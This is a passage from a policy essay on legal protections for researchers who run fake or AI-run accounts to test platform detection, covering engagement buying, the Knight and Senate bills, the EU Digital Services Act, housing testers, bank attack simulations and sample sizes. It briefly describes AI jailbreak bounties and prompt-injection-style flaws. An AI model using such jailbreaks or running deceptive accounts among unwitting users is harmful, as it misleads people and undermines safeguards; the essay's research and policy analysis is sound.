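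The purchases produced useful evidence in return. Latvia's financial intelligence unit found 681 payments to RU1 and 1,307 to UK2. RU1's income was very high in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards. This pattern is consistent with political demand but does not prove it, because the unit could not see who the customers were.

The report also raises a sanctions concern about the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, not the researchers. The seller RU1 appears to receive money through a Binance wallet. EU law bars the companies it covers from providing such wallets to Russian nationals, residents and firms, and in October 2025 the EU widened the ban to other crypto services and some payments. Binance could therefore be in breach if EU law applies to the part of the company that runs the wallet and if the seller belongs to one of those groups, but the researchers did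 not establish either point.

A researcher who buys engagement also risks paying someone on a sanctions list. Separate EU and US rules prohibit such payments, and platforms cannot waive them. US authorities can impose civil penalties even on someone who did not know whom they were paying. Most of the NATO center's payments proved untraceable, so a university could not promise its lawyers that no money would reach a listed person.

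Sellers may also deliver more than the customer wants, as they did with the center's Instagram advertisements. Researchers have good reason to run their own accounts instead where that method can answer the question, because they can better control the size of the test and don't pay manipulators.

### Political operations that claim to be research

A participant in a covert political operation has already explained it as research. In December 2017, Doug Jones, a Democrat, narrowly won a special election for the US Senate in Alabama. A year later, *The New York Times* reported that a small group had used deceptive Facebook pages and Twitter accounts against his opponent, Roy Moore. According to an internal report on the project, the group had tried to make it look as though Russian bots were supporting Moore. One participant, Jonathon Morgan, ran a company that studied Russian disinformation.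 He said the project was meant to help him understand such campaigns, and that he had designed it to have almost no effect on the election.

The project had a budget of about $100,000 in a race that cost $51 million, so he may be right about the effect. But voters could not have known they were part of an experiment, and the research explanation came only after a newspaper exposed the project. No safe harbor existed at the time, but a badly written one would have given the group a better excuse. The rules should therefore exclude tests that post about candidates or try to influence voters.

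Governments have less need of a safe harbor, because they have run fake accounts without one. In 2022, Meta said that people associated with the US military were behind a network it had removed. Governments could still use a university or contractor as cover. The Knight First Amendment Institute's draft bill guards against this by denying protection to researchers who give the information they collect to a government entity. That seems too broad for tests of manipulation, because it could stop a researcher from giving raw evidence to a regulator that wanted to check a platform's figures.

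### Punishing the researchers

Political pressure on researchers has grown in the United States even though the country has no safe harbor for them. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts much of this pressure. In 2023, a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university program that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. Facing that inquiry and private lawsuits, the Observatory lost its funding and its leaders, and wound down.

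In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. The internal memorandum behind the policy extended to any foreign national "complicit in" such censorship. That December, the State Department told consular officers to review the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. If officers found work in fact-checking, content moderation, or trust and safety, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible.

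On December 23, Rubio barred five people from the country. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for disinformation risk; Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that X had sued over its reports. Ahmed was already living in Washington as a permanent resident, and Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier.

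Connecticut Public (2025) quoted a defender of the visa guidance as saying that letting foreigners lead such censorship "would both insult and injure the American people". This complaint has some force against officials who can fine a platform for what its users say. Breton, for instance, warned Elon Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties under European law. The complaint has much less force against people who publish findings. CCDH also campaigns, pressing platforms and advertisers to act on its reports, but Americans may lawfully do the same.

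The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the policy in March 2026. It told the court that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or avoided conferences, and that a few planned to leave the country. On July 14, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by discriminating against one side of a public debate. In November he confirmed that the suspension also covers a paragraph the two sides had disputed, according to filings listed on the *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition.

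Ahmed did worse in his own suit against detention and deportation, which Loretta Preska, a federal judge in New York, dismissed on September 8. Singh and Raymond (2026) report in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* that she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeals ruling left her without jurisdiction. To let him appeal, she kept an earlier order against his detention in effect for five business days.

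The December guidance listed "trust and safety" and work against disinformation. A consular officer reading a résumé could easily put a researcher who tests whether X removes fake accounts in either category, even though she isn't asking X to remove anyone's opinions. Foreign students and staff do much of the work in American computer science departments, so a lab might avoid such tests even if its director is a citizen.

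A platform's promise not to sue doesn't bind the State Department or Congress, so it offers no protection against them. It could even add to the risk, because the best defense against false claims of research is a record, made in advance, of who is running which accounts and why. That record would also give a hostile government a list of names. Congressional investigators have already demanded documents from Stanford. Whoever keeps such a record should collect as few names as the job requires, preferably store them beyond the reach of the government most likely to ask for them, and delete them when they are no longer needed.

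## Which existing or proposed protections would cover such a test?

No law, bill or company policy clearly protects a researcher whose test accounts deceive ordinary users. A few would probably cover a live test that keeps strangers out, though their drafters were thinking of other research. The closest is a bill that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in January 2022, after Facebook refused to add an exemption to its terms.

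### The Knight bill

The Knight First Amendment Institute's bill would stop anyone from suing or prosecuting a person for collecting certain information from a platform as part of a journalism or research project. The project would have to meet five conditions:

- the researcher collects the information automatically, from users who volunteer it, or through research accounts;
- the project's purpose is to inform the public about matters of public concern;
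- she uses the information for nothing else, protects users' privacy, and gives nothing to a government entity;
- she takes "reasonable measures to avoid misleading the platform's users" when she creates and uses research accounts;
- the project does not materially burden the platform's technical operation.

The bill covers publicly visible information, even if people have to log in to see it, and information about ads, including how advertisers targeted them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have 180 days to define the vaguer terms, and it could add other kinds of information that pose little risk to users' privacy.

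Observing a platform would easily qualify for the bill's protection. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate used an automated tool to collect public posts for a published report, so X's contract claim against it would probably have failed at the start under the bill.

Probing would usually qualify too. The Institute had in mind accounts that test how a platform responds to users of different apparent races, genders or political views. One of its examples, TheirTube, simulates YouTube viewers who don't talk to anyone, so they can hardly mislead other users. They do give YouTube a false picture of who is watching, but the condition protects a platform's users, not the platform.

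A live test is harder to fit under the bill, partly because the bill protects collecting information, while a live tester also publishes posts under false names. She could argue that research accounts are a permitted method, that an account has to post something to be a fair test, and that her result is public information because anyone can usually see whether a platform has removed an account. A court might accept these arguments, but the Institute's examples all involve accounts that observe what a platform does and don't talk to people.

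The condition about misleading users is the bigger obstacle. It requires only reasonable measures to avoid misleading them, and the FTC would decide which measures are enough. Suppose a researcher's AI-run accounts post about cooking in a closed group and reply only to one another. Keeping the group closed looks like a reasonable measure, so this test would probably qualify. But if the accounts answered strangers' questions, the test would depend on misleading users. Debriefing those users promptly would correct their false belief, but only after they had been misled. The FTC could try to define reasonable measures so that debriefing was enough, but a platform would have a good argument that the rule contradicted the statute.

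Volunteer moderators are also users, at least on Reddit, where they hold ordinary accounts. A test inside an existing forum would therefore mislead some users even if no other member noticed it, unless the moderators had agreed beforehand. The condition about burdens would protect moderators less, because it covers only a platform's technical operation, and a test could waste many hours of their time without slowing the platform's servers.

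The bill would only partly cover studies that buy fake engagement, such as those by the NATO-accredited center in Riga. It would cover counting which accounts a platform removes, since that is collecting information, but buying likes is not one of its listed methods. The bill also defines research accounts as accounts that are used only for the research and exist no longer than it requires. The accounts that supply the likes don't qualify, because they belong to sellers who use them for many customers.

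A project that met every condition would get a legal safe harbor, but platforms could keep their technical barriers and build new ones. Researchers who got past those barriers would stay protected. This partly suits a live tester, who wants the platform to remove her test accounts if it can. But the bill would not have stopped Facebook from suspending Laura Edelson's and Damon McCoy's accounts, because the safe harbor is a defense against lawsuits and nobody had sued them.

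### The Senate's versions

The *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, copies the Institute's safe harbor almost word for word. It drops the ban on giving information to the government, so a researcher could show a regulator her raw evidence, but it keeps the condition about misleading users unchanged. It covers only platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States.

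Most of the 2022 bill is about data that platforms hold. Researchers at US universities and nonprofits could submit projects to the National Science Foundation and the FTC. If the agencies approved a project, the platform would have to supply the data needed for it. An ethics board would first have to approve the research or find that it didn't need approval.

This would not authorize anyone to run fake accounts, but it could make a live test more informative. A researcher who knew only that X had removed 12 of her 50 accounts might learn from X's records whether software or staff had caught them, and whether a user had reported them. But the FTC would review the results for personal information and trade secrets before publication. A platform could argue that almost any detailed finding about its detectors exposed a trade secret.

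The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, less than two weeks after its introduction, and a 2023 version also lapsed. In 2025, Coons drafted a narrower safe harbor as an amendment to a bill against child sexual exploitation. The text, which the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee has posted, would bar lawsuits only by platforms and their owners. Unlike the Knight bill, it would not grant general immunity from prosecution. However, collecting information in line with its conditions would not, by itself, count as unauthorized access, which should help against a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

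The amendment also removes the statutory condition that researchers take care not to mislead people. Instead, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write regulations ensuring that researchers take reasonable measures to avoid misleading people. A live tester could do better or worse than under the Knight bill, because the department could write sensible rules for closed tests or exclude any account that posts.

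Another clause addresses the risk that a hostile government will demand researchers' files. It would bar agencies from forcing a protected researcher to hand over information she had collected about a person for use in investigating that person. It would not protect records about the researcher herself, such as a register of who runs which test accounts.

Coons and Cassidy reintroduced the full bill on December 1, 2025, as the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Its backers include Mozilla, the American Psychological Association and the Anti-Defamation League, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). The Knight Institute called it "a vital step in the right direction".

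Republican David McCormick became the third senator to sponsor the bill in January 2026, but it has had no recorded vote, according to *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary by the legislative tracker PRIA. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

The safe harbor in the new bill appears to resemble Coons's amendment. PRIA describes it as protection from platforms' lawsuits for people who collect publicly available information. Another tracker, Policy Soup, adds in its summary, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, that it covers research accounts. If it also leaves deception to later regulations, a live tester would not know whether she was protected until an agency had written them. Researchers who watch or probe platforms would benefit much more from the bill, and sooner.

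### What the EU's Digital Services Act provides

The EU's Digital Services Act, which is already in force, requires large platforms to do more for researchers than any American law does. It mainly gives researchers access to data rather than permission to experiment.

The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to services that about 10% of the EU's population uses each month. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, designated Reddit as one of these services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A service has four months to comply after designation, so Reddit, where the University of Zurich's experiment took place, is only now coming under these rules.

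Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that arise from their design or use, including risks to elections and public debate. They must consider how deliberate manipulation affects those risks, including inauthentic use and automated exploitation of the service. AI agents running fake accounts fit both descriptions. A separate article requires platforms to take reasonable measures against the risks they find.

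Under Article 34, a platform writes its own risk assessment and does not have to measure how many fake accounts it misses. An independent measurement of the share it catches would therefore help the Commission judge whether the assessment was honest. The Commission has already taken enforcement action over this kind of manipulation, opening proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The proceedings partly concern how TikTok handled the risk of coordinated fake accounts exploiting its recommendations.

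Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. One covers data that anyone can see on the platform, which the platform must promptly provide to researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure, and will use it to study the risks covered by Article 34.

The other procedure covers data that only the platform can see. A researcher at a research organization applies to a national regulator, usually Ireland's for the big American platforms. If the regulator approves her and her project, it tells the platform to hand over the data. This procedure became usable in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. A researcher may use it to study risks and whether a platform's measures against them work.

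In principle, a researcher could use internal data to check Meta's claim that fake accounts make up about 4% or 5% of Facebook's daily users. She could request a random sample of active accounts, with enough information to judge which were fake, and make her own estimate. She would still have no known total to compare it with, and she would miss some fakes, as Meta had. Meta could also ask the regulator to change the request on the grounds that the data would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. It could easily raise both objections to sharing data about fake-account detection.

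Neither kind of access allows a researcher to create accounts, and the Act gives her no general protection against lawsuits by platforms. It does put some pressure on platforms whose terms of service ban automated collection, as it did on X in 2025.

### The fine on X

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. It found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation, that X's advertisement archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use, and that X had failed to give researchers the access to public data that Article 40 requires (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

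On the last point, the Commission objected that X's application process was cumbersome and that researchers could no longer collect the data independently, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. A platform that bans all automated collection therefore risks a fine if it applies the ban to researchers who qualify under Article 40. This protects researchers who observe platforms, but it doesn't cover fake accounts, because the duty is to provide access to data.

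In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the last two breaches. X will give researchers free access through its data interface and process their applications much faster, and an independent auditor will check the results, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X has six months to carry out the plan. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026), but the Commission accepted it anyway and promised to monitor X closely.

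X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens.

In October 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok, like X, had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. A preliminary finding is not a decision, and the companies could respond or offer changes.

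The investigation of X took about two years, and X has until January 2027 to carry out its plan. Researchers will therefore have waited more than three years from the start of the investigation for proper access to public posts. Suing may not speed this up, because according to Peers, the EU's courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act. A platform that resists this much over public posts is unlikely to accept a broad reading of the law that lets researchers run fake accounts.

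### Could an auditor run the test?

Article 37 might give a live tester more protection than Article 40 does. It requires each of these platforms to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The auditors check, among other things, whether the platform has properly assessed its risks and taken adequate measures against them. The platform must give the auditors the data and access to premises they need, answer their questions, and not hamper their work.

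The article does not mention live tests, but the Commission's more detailed audit rules, adopted in 2023, allow auditors to use tests. The rules define tests broadly enough to include measurements and experiments, so running fake accounts to see how many the platform removes would seem to qualify. But the rules don't expressly permit auditors to deceive users, and the clearest examples of tests they give are checks on algorithms.

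The auditor's protection probably depends on whether the platform agrees to the test. If it agrees, it can waive its own terms, and no one could then reasonably accuse the auditor of unauthorized access. If it refuses, the auditor could argue that the refusal hampers the audit, but no court appears to have ruled on that argument. The auditor would at least have to explain what it could not check in its report, which the public could eventually read.

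An auditor would also have one advantage over an outside tester, because it could compare the results with the platform's internal records. It could see, for example, that the platform flagged a fake account on the second day but left it up for a month because nobody reviewed the flag. An outsider would see only that the account stayed up.

The main weakness is that the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars firms that have done other work for the platform in the past year and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but a firm that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The platform could also warn its detection staff that a test was coming. A serious auditor would tell only a few managers, as is done when companies commission simulated break-ins to test their security.

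The platform's consent would still not cover users who had not agreed to the test. An auditor whose accounts argued with Reddit users would face the same objections as the Zurich team, so the strongest case is for a closed test. An academic could take part only if the audit firm brought her in and she met the same independence rules. Article 37 protects the auditor's work but not a researcher acting on her own.

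### Protections for testing AI models

People who test AI models have made more progress toward protection than people who test platforms, though much of it is voluntary. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbor in March 2024 because AI companies could suspend outside testers for the same behavior they paid invited testers to try. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Companies feared that bad actors would pose as researchers, so Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants. That way, an AI company would not choose its own critics.

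A larger group led by Longpre returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which looks beyond lawsuits to what happens after someone finds a flaw. The paper calls for standard reports, rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programs at AI companies that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing matters because a flaw in one AI model often appears in other companies' models, so telling only one company may leave most users exposed.

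That last proposal, a shared reporting system, would suit tests of platforms fairly well. The NATO-accredited center found the same sellers' fake accounts working for many clients, and a method that works on Instagram may also work on TikTok. But the 2025 proposals were written for AI models, and a shared reporting system would not protect a researcher who ran fake accounts to find the weakness.

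In January 2026, HackerOne turned part of this program into a standard statement on AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, not to sue, to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work. The statement binds only companies that adopt it and covers only AI systems they own or control.

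AI companies also run bounties for safety problems, but these are usually narrow. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous requests. OpenAI offered the same sum for one that worked against GPT-5 on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It chose participants from applicants and trusted testers and required them to sign nondisclosure agreements. These terms make sense when the findings could help someone make a weapon, but they would be a poor model for testing a platform, because the public has a strong interest in the catch rate and can learn it without learning how to evade detection.

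Google's bounty program for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for reports of flaws such as tricking an AI assistant into taking harmful actions in someone's account. It does not pay for getting a model to produce objectionable content, which Google prefers people to report through the product itself. A researcher who got Gemini to write propaganda would therefore probably earn nothing from this program, let alone get permission to post the propaganda.

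### The refused copyright exemption

Supporters of AI research also sought an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on breaking digital locks, so that researchers could study bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it in the 2024 review of exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

The Register did not dispute the value of the research. Her main objection was that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from AI companies' control over their own online services, not from the law on digital locks. If a company closes a researcher's account for asking a chatbot forbidden questions, an exemption from the ban on breaking those locks does not require the company to reopen it. The refusal stands until at least October 2027, when the next set of exemptions is due.

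This disappointed people who test AI models, but it makes little difference to someone testing a live platform. She doesn't need the exemption, because opening an account on X and posting about soup doesn't break a lock on a copyrighted work. The Register's reasoning fits her even better than it fits the people who requested the exemption, since her problems are account suspension and breach of contract.

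### Why a model's safe harbor stops at the model

The protections for AI research are designed for cases where the company giving permission owns the system being tested, but a live test of manipulation usually involves two companies. If Anthropic gave a researcher a safe harbor, she could test how readily its Claude models invent a false identity, but Anthropic could not authorize her to use that identity on Reddit.

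The researcher could do part of the work without Reddit by asking Claude to write a month of posts for an invented voter, recording whether it refused, and publishing none of them. A broad safe harbor for AI research should cover that. This would test Anthropic's safeguards but not Reddit's ability to catch the account.

If a platform such as TikTok adopted HackerOne's statement for its own AI systems, someone who probed its recommendations with research accounts could argue quite convincingly that she was testing the platform's AI in good faith, since recommendation systems and fake-account detectors are mostly AI systems that the platform owns. A live tester could make the same argument about the detector, but it would be weaker, because the definition of good faith that HackerOne uses for security research requires her to plan to avoid any harm, and because a company can exclude fake accounts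 from its program's scope. Meta let one team test for advertising abuse through its bug bounty, which suggests that specific written permission would be a more dependable protection than a clever reading of a general one.

The table shows how far each instrument would reach as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Watching | Probing | Live test of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight bill and the 2022 Senate version | Never enacted | Yes | Yes, if the accounts don't mislead users | Probably, if strangers are kept out; otherwise probably not |
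| Coons's 2025 amendment | Proposed | Yes, against platforms' lawsuits | Yes, against platforms' lawsuits | Depends on regulations that nobody has written |
| 2025 Senate bill | In committee; lapses on January 3, 2027, unless enacted | Yes, against platforms' lawsuits | Apparently yes | Doubtful if the test reaches strangers |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | In force | Yes, for researchers who qualify | No permission to open accounts | No, though the data could help to check a result |
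| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force | Yes, for the platform's auditor | Probably, for the auditor | Possibly, for the auditor, in a closed test |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposals, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary proposals | No | Only of an AI company's own models | No |
| HackerOne's AI research statement | Binds companies that adopt it | No | Arguably, if the platform adopts it | A weak argument, even if the platform adopts it |
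| AI companies' safety bounties | In force, with narrow scopes | No | Only of the company's own AI products | No |
| Copyright exemption for AI research | Refused in 2024 | No | No | No, and a live tester wouldn't need it |

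## What would a workable arrangement look like?

Some fields already let outsiders deceive the people who run a live service in order to test it. In the United States, testers pose as renters to find out whether landlords discriminate. In the EU, regulators make large banks hire people to attack their systems without telling most of their staff. Platform tests could borrow from both practices, though neither fits completely.

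### Housing testers

On the same three days in March 1978, Sylvia Coleman and R. Kent Willis each asked Havens Realty, which owned two apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia, whether it had anything to rent. According to their complaint, Havens told Coleman, who was Black, that it had no apartments, and told Willis, who was white, that it did. Neither was looking for an apartment; they were testers for a local nonprofit that wanted to know whether Havens was steering renters by race.

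In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982, reproduced on Justia), the Supreme Court unanimously held that testers could sue over racially motivated lies about whether a home was available, even if they never wanted the home. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court reasoned that a tester who hears this lie has suffered the harm the law is meant to prevent, even if she expected it. Willis, another tester, had no such claim because he was told the truth. Coleman missed the 180-day deadline for her own claim as a tester, but later testers could rely on the principle.

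Housing tests don't need advance approval from the landlord or anyone else. Nonprofits run most of them, according to HUD User, a research service of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The Justice Department has run its own tests since 1992, using private groups and trained volunteers from its non-legal staff. According to its *Fair Housing Testing Program* page, these tests provided evidence in 111 resolved cases, which brought in more than $15.3 million.

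Groups that test with federal grants must follow the federal regulations in *Fair Housing Initiatives Program* (eCFR, 1995) on who may be a tester. Testers need training or experience. They may not have a financial interest in the result, be related to anyone in the case, compete with the business under test, or have worked for it in the past year. The original 1989 guidelines also allowed federally funded tests only in response to a "bona fide allegation" (Federal Register, 2024), but the current rules don't have this limit.

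The rules on conflicts of interest could apply to platform testing almost unchanged. These rules would exclude a rival platform's employees and probably anyone who sells software for detecting fake accounts. Reviving the old requirement for an allegation would be a mistake, because users seldom complain about fakes that fool them.

Housing tests also offer a useful design. Coleman and Willis asked the same question, so the difference in the answers they received suggested that race was the reason. A platform tester could likewise match each AI-run account with a human-run account that posts similar material. If the platform removed both kinds equally often, it would probably be reacting to something other than AI. No source proposes this design for platforms, but it would have helped explain why Reddit's filters caught 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts.

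However, the legal protection for housing testers doesn't carry over to platform researchers. *Havens* lets testers sue a landlord, but platform researchers need protection from being sued. The ruling also depends on a statute that entitles everyone to a truthful answer about housing, and no American law entitles users to a platform free of fake accounts. Finally, a housing tester briefly deceives only the business under test, while a platform tester whose accounts talk to strangers deceives the people the platform's defenses are supposed to protect.

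A testing program that depends on one government's grants can lose them without any change in the law. Fair housing groups faced this risk in July 2026, when HUD issued grant terms that would have shut every local group out of one year's money. Those groups handle more than 74% of housing discrimination complaints, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Rep. Al Green (2026). *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (Glover, 2026) reports that a federal judge threw out the plan on August 26.

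### Attacks on banks

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), large banks and some other financial firms must undergo a simulated attack on their working systems at least every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees the tests of the most important banks, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow. The method began as a voluntary framework, whose current edition is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details and follows the framework closely.

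A test begins when the regulator notifies a bank that one is due. The bank appoints a small control team, and almost no other employees know about the test. The control team hires one group of specialists to work out who might plausibly attack the bank, and usually another to imitate those attackers. The bank's board approves the scope, and the regulator's test manager checks the scope, the testers and the plan. The attack then lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress reports.

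The bank agrees to the test by contract, but the staff who defend its systems are not told about it. The European Commission reasons that defenders who knew about a test would be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions", which would change the result. Testers may also trick other employees into giving them access. Customers should not notice the test, because testers may not deliberately interrupt the bank's important services.

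Testers may test only the agreed systems and may not disclose the results without permission. Their contracts should forbid them to threaten, blackmail or bribe employees. They need insurance, references from at least five earlier jobs, and a way to shut their tools down. The control team can halt the test at any time, and the regulator's test manager can refuse to recognize the test if someone cheats or it does not stay secret.

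After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The defenders write their own report and replay the attack with the testers, and the bank gives the regulator a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The ECB encourages regulators to have different people manage the test and supervise the bank. This separation makes it easier for the bank to treat the test as practice.

The most useful part of the ECB's framework to copy is that a few people consent to the test while most don't know about it. The ECB designed the framework so that other industries, such as telecommunications, could adopt it, but three features would have to change for platforms.

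A bank test produces no pass or fail, and its results stay confidential. That suits a test meant to help a bank learn, but it would keep a platform's catch rate from users and regulators. The control team may also help testers who get stuck, for example by giving them access to a system, which would make the measurement unreliable in a platform test. If a bank uses the full six months for preparation, the test and the reports that follow can easily take more than a year, and a platform may have replaced its detection software by then.

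### Who should approve a test?

Any of four bodies could decide whether a platform test is acceptable: the platform itself, an independent board, a regulator, or a court that judges the test afterwards. The ratings in the table are judgments based on the cases in earlier sections and the two fields above.

| Gatekeeper | Independence | Speed | Secrecy from the team being tested | Resistance to abuse |
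|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Low, since it chooses its own critics | Days if it is willing, never if it isn't | Depends on a few managers keeping quiet | Good against impostors, poor against private deals |
| An independent board | High, if no single funder can close it | Weeks | Good, since almost nobody at the platform needs to know | Good, if it checks plans beforehand and publishes its decisions |
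| A regulator | High toward platforms, lower toward its own government | Months | Good, as the bank tests show | Good against impostors, weaker against political pressure |
| A court, afterwards | High | Years | Complete | Mixed, since judges can examine the evidence but can't prevent the harm |

Platforms can protect researchers most simply by approving the tests themselves, because they only have to waive their own rules. But Facebook took several months to refuse the Knight First Amendment Institute's request, and Uber used its bounty program to disguise a payment to criminals. Leaving protection to the courts avoids both problems, but few researchers could afford a long lawsuit. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, and the appeal was still undecided in late 2026.

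Regulators have the power that the other gatekeepers lack. But Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed platform rules as a political weapon, punishing only the companies they dislike. A regulator that approves tests could similarly approve only tests of companies the government dislikes.

An independent board seems the best choice for judging individual tests, but it has no legal power over a platform. X could sue a researcher whose test the board had approved. The board therefore needs the platform's consent, which it can get without revealing when a test will happen. The platform would sign one agreement, lasting perhaps two years, to permit any test the board approves within fixed limits. It could decline to renew the agreement but could not withdraw from it during a test. A regulator could inspect the board's work periodically, and courts would still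 hear disputes.

This arrangement is an illustration, since no source proposes exactly this. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues come closest. They suggest an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that would collect and verify evidence of influence campaigns and give vetted researchers protected environments for analysis. They do not suggest that it approve live tests.

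Such a board should have several funding sources, with the amounts fixed years in advance, so that neither a platform nor a government can close it over one result. Its members could follow the housing testers' rule, which bars people who have recently worked for the company being tested. The board should also publish how many tests it approved, refused and stopped each year, because otherwise a platform could persuade it to suppress an embarrassing test.

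### How big must a test be?

Suppose a university team wants to know what share of AI-run accounts a platform removes within six weeks, and the platform has signed the agreement.

If the platform removes half the accounts and catches each one independently of the others, the 95% margin of error for *n* accounts is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). With 100 accounts, the margin is about ±10 percentage points, so the true removal rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many accounts.

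Testing only a handful of accounts gives almost no information about how often a platform removes them. X removed two of the four accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues posted from, which is consistent with a true removal rate from about 7% to 93%.

The accounts in a swarm are unlikely to be independent, though, because a platform that catches one may trace the rest. Statisticians measure this dependence with a within-group correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the fates of accounts in a group are unrelated and 1 when the whole group survives or disappears together. The equivalent number of independent accounts is the sample size divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of accounts in each group.

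For ten groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 100 accounts then count as about 27 independent ones, and the margin grows to ±19 points. That is still too narrow, because ten groups are too few to estimate reliably how much groups differ. The usual correction widens the margin to about ±22 points.

The table assumes that the platform removes half the accounts and that the correlation within groups is 0.3. It leaves out the correction for having few groups.

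| Accounts | Grouping | Worth how many independent accounts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 100 | ±10 points |
| 100 | 50 pairs | 77 | ±11 points |
| 100 | 20 groups of five | 45 | ±15 points |
| 100 | 10 groups of ten | 27 | ±19 points |
| 360 | 36 groups of ten | 97 | ±10 points |
| 400 | None | 400 | ±5 points |

The team cannot know the correlation beforehand, so 0.3 is only an assumption. If all the accounts in each group gave the same result, 100 accounts in ten groups would be only as informative as ten independent accounts, with a margin of about ±31 percentage points. A small pilot would give the team a rough estimate of the correlation but would require a few more fake accounts.

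The team should test accounts in groups, because the reason for testing is that AI agents may be able to work together. Using 100 unconnected accounts would give a better margin of error than 100 grouped ones, but it would measure how well the platform catches lone bots. With groups of ten, the team needs 360 accounts for a margin of about ±10.

Whether 360 accounts is too many depends on whom they reach. Meta was already acting against about 12 million fake Facebook accounts a day in late 2025, so a few hundred more would hardly burden its systems. If the accounts stay in private groups and reply only to one another, they reach nobody else. But if each account talks to five strangers, the team deceives 1,800 people. With 100 accounts, it would deceive 500 people, but its margin of error would be ±19.

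The limit on the number of accounts should therefore depend on how much contact those accounts have with the public. A closed test can be fairly large and precise, but a test that involves strangers should be small, and the researchers will have to accept imprecise results.

An imprecise estimate can still be useful if the platform does very badly. If the true removal rate is 10%, testing ten groups of ten accounts gives a margin of about ±11 points, enough to show that most of the accounts survive. Small tests are much worse at showing improvement, because the margin for the change between two rounds is about 1.4 times the margin for each. If a platform removed half the accounts in the first round, its removal rate would have to rise by about 14 points before the team could rule out luck with 360 accounts per round, or by about 27 points with 100 accounts in ten groups.

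### From proposal to publication

The team settles on a closed test with 360 accounts. Before opening any of them, it sends the board a plan stating the research question, the number of accounts, what they will post, how long they will run and what counts as removal. The team defines removal in advance because a platform can hide an account's posts without deleting the account, and a team that chose its definition after the test could pick the one that made the platform look worse. The plan also includes permission from the company whose AI model will run the accounts.

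The accounts will post about recipes and gardening, and avoid elections, health and real people. Each will belong to a private group of ten. The board takes up to four weeks to approve the plan or send it back.

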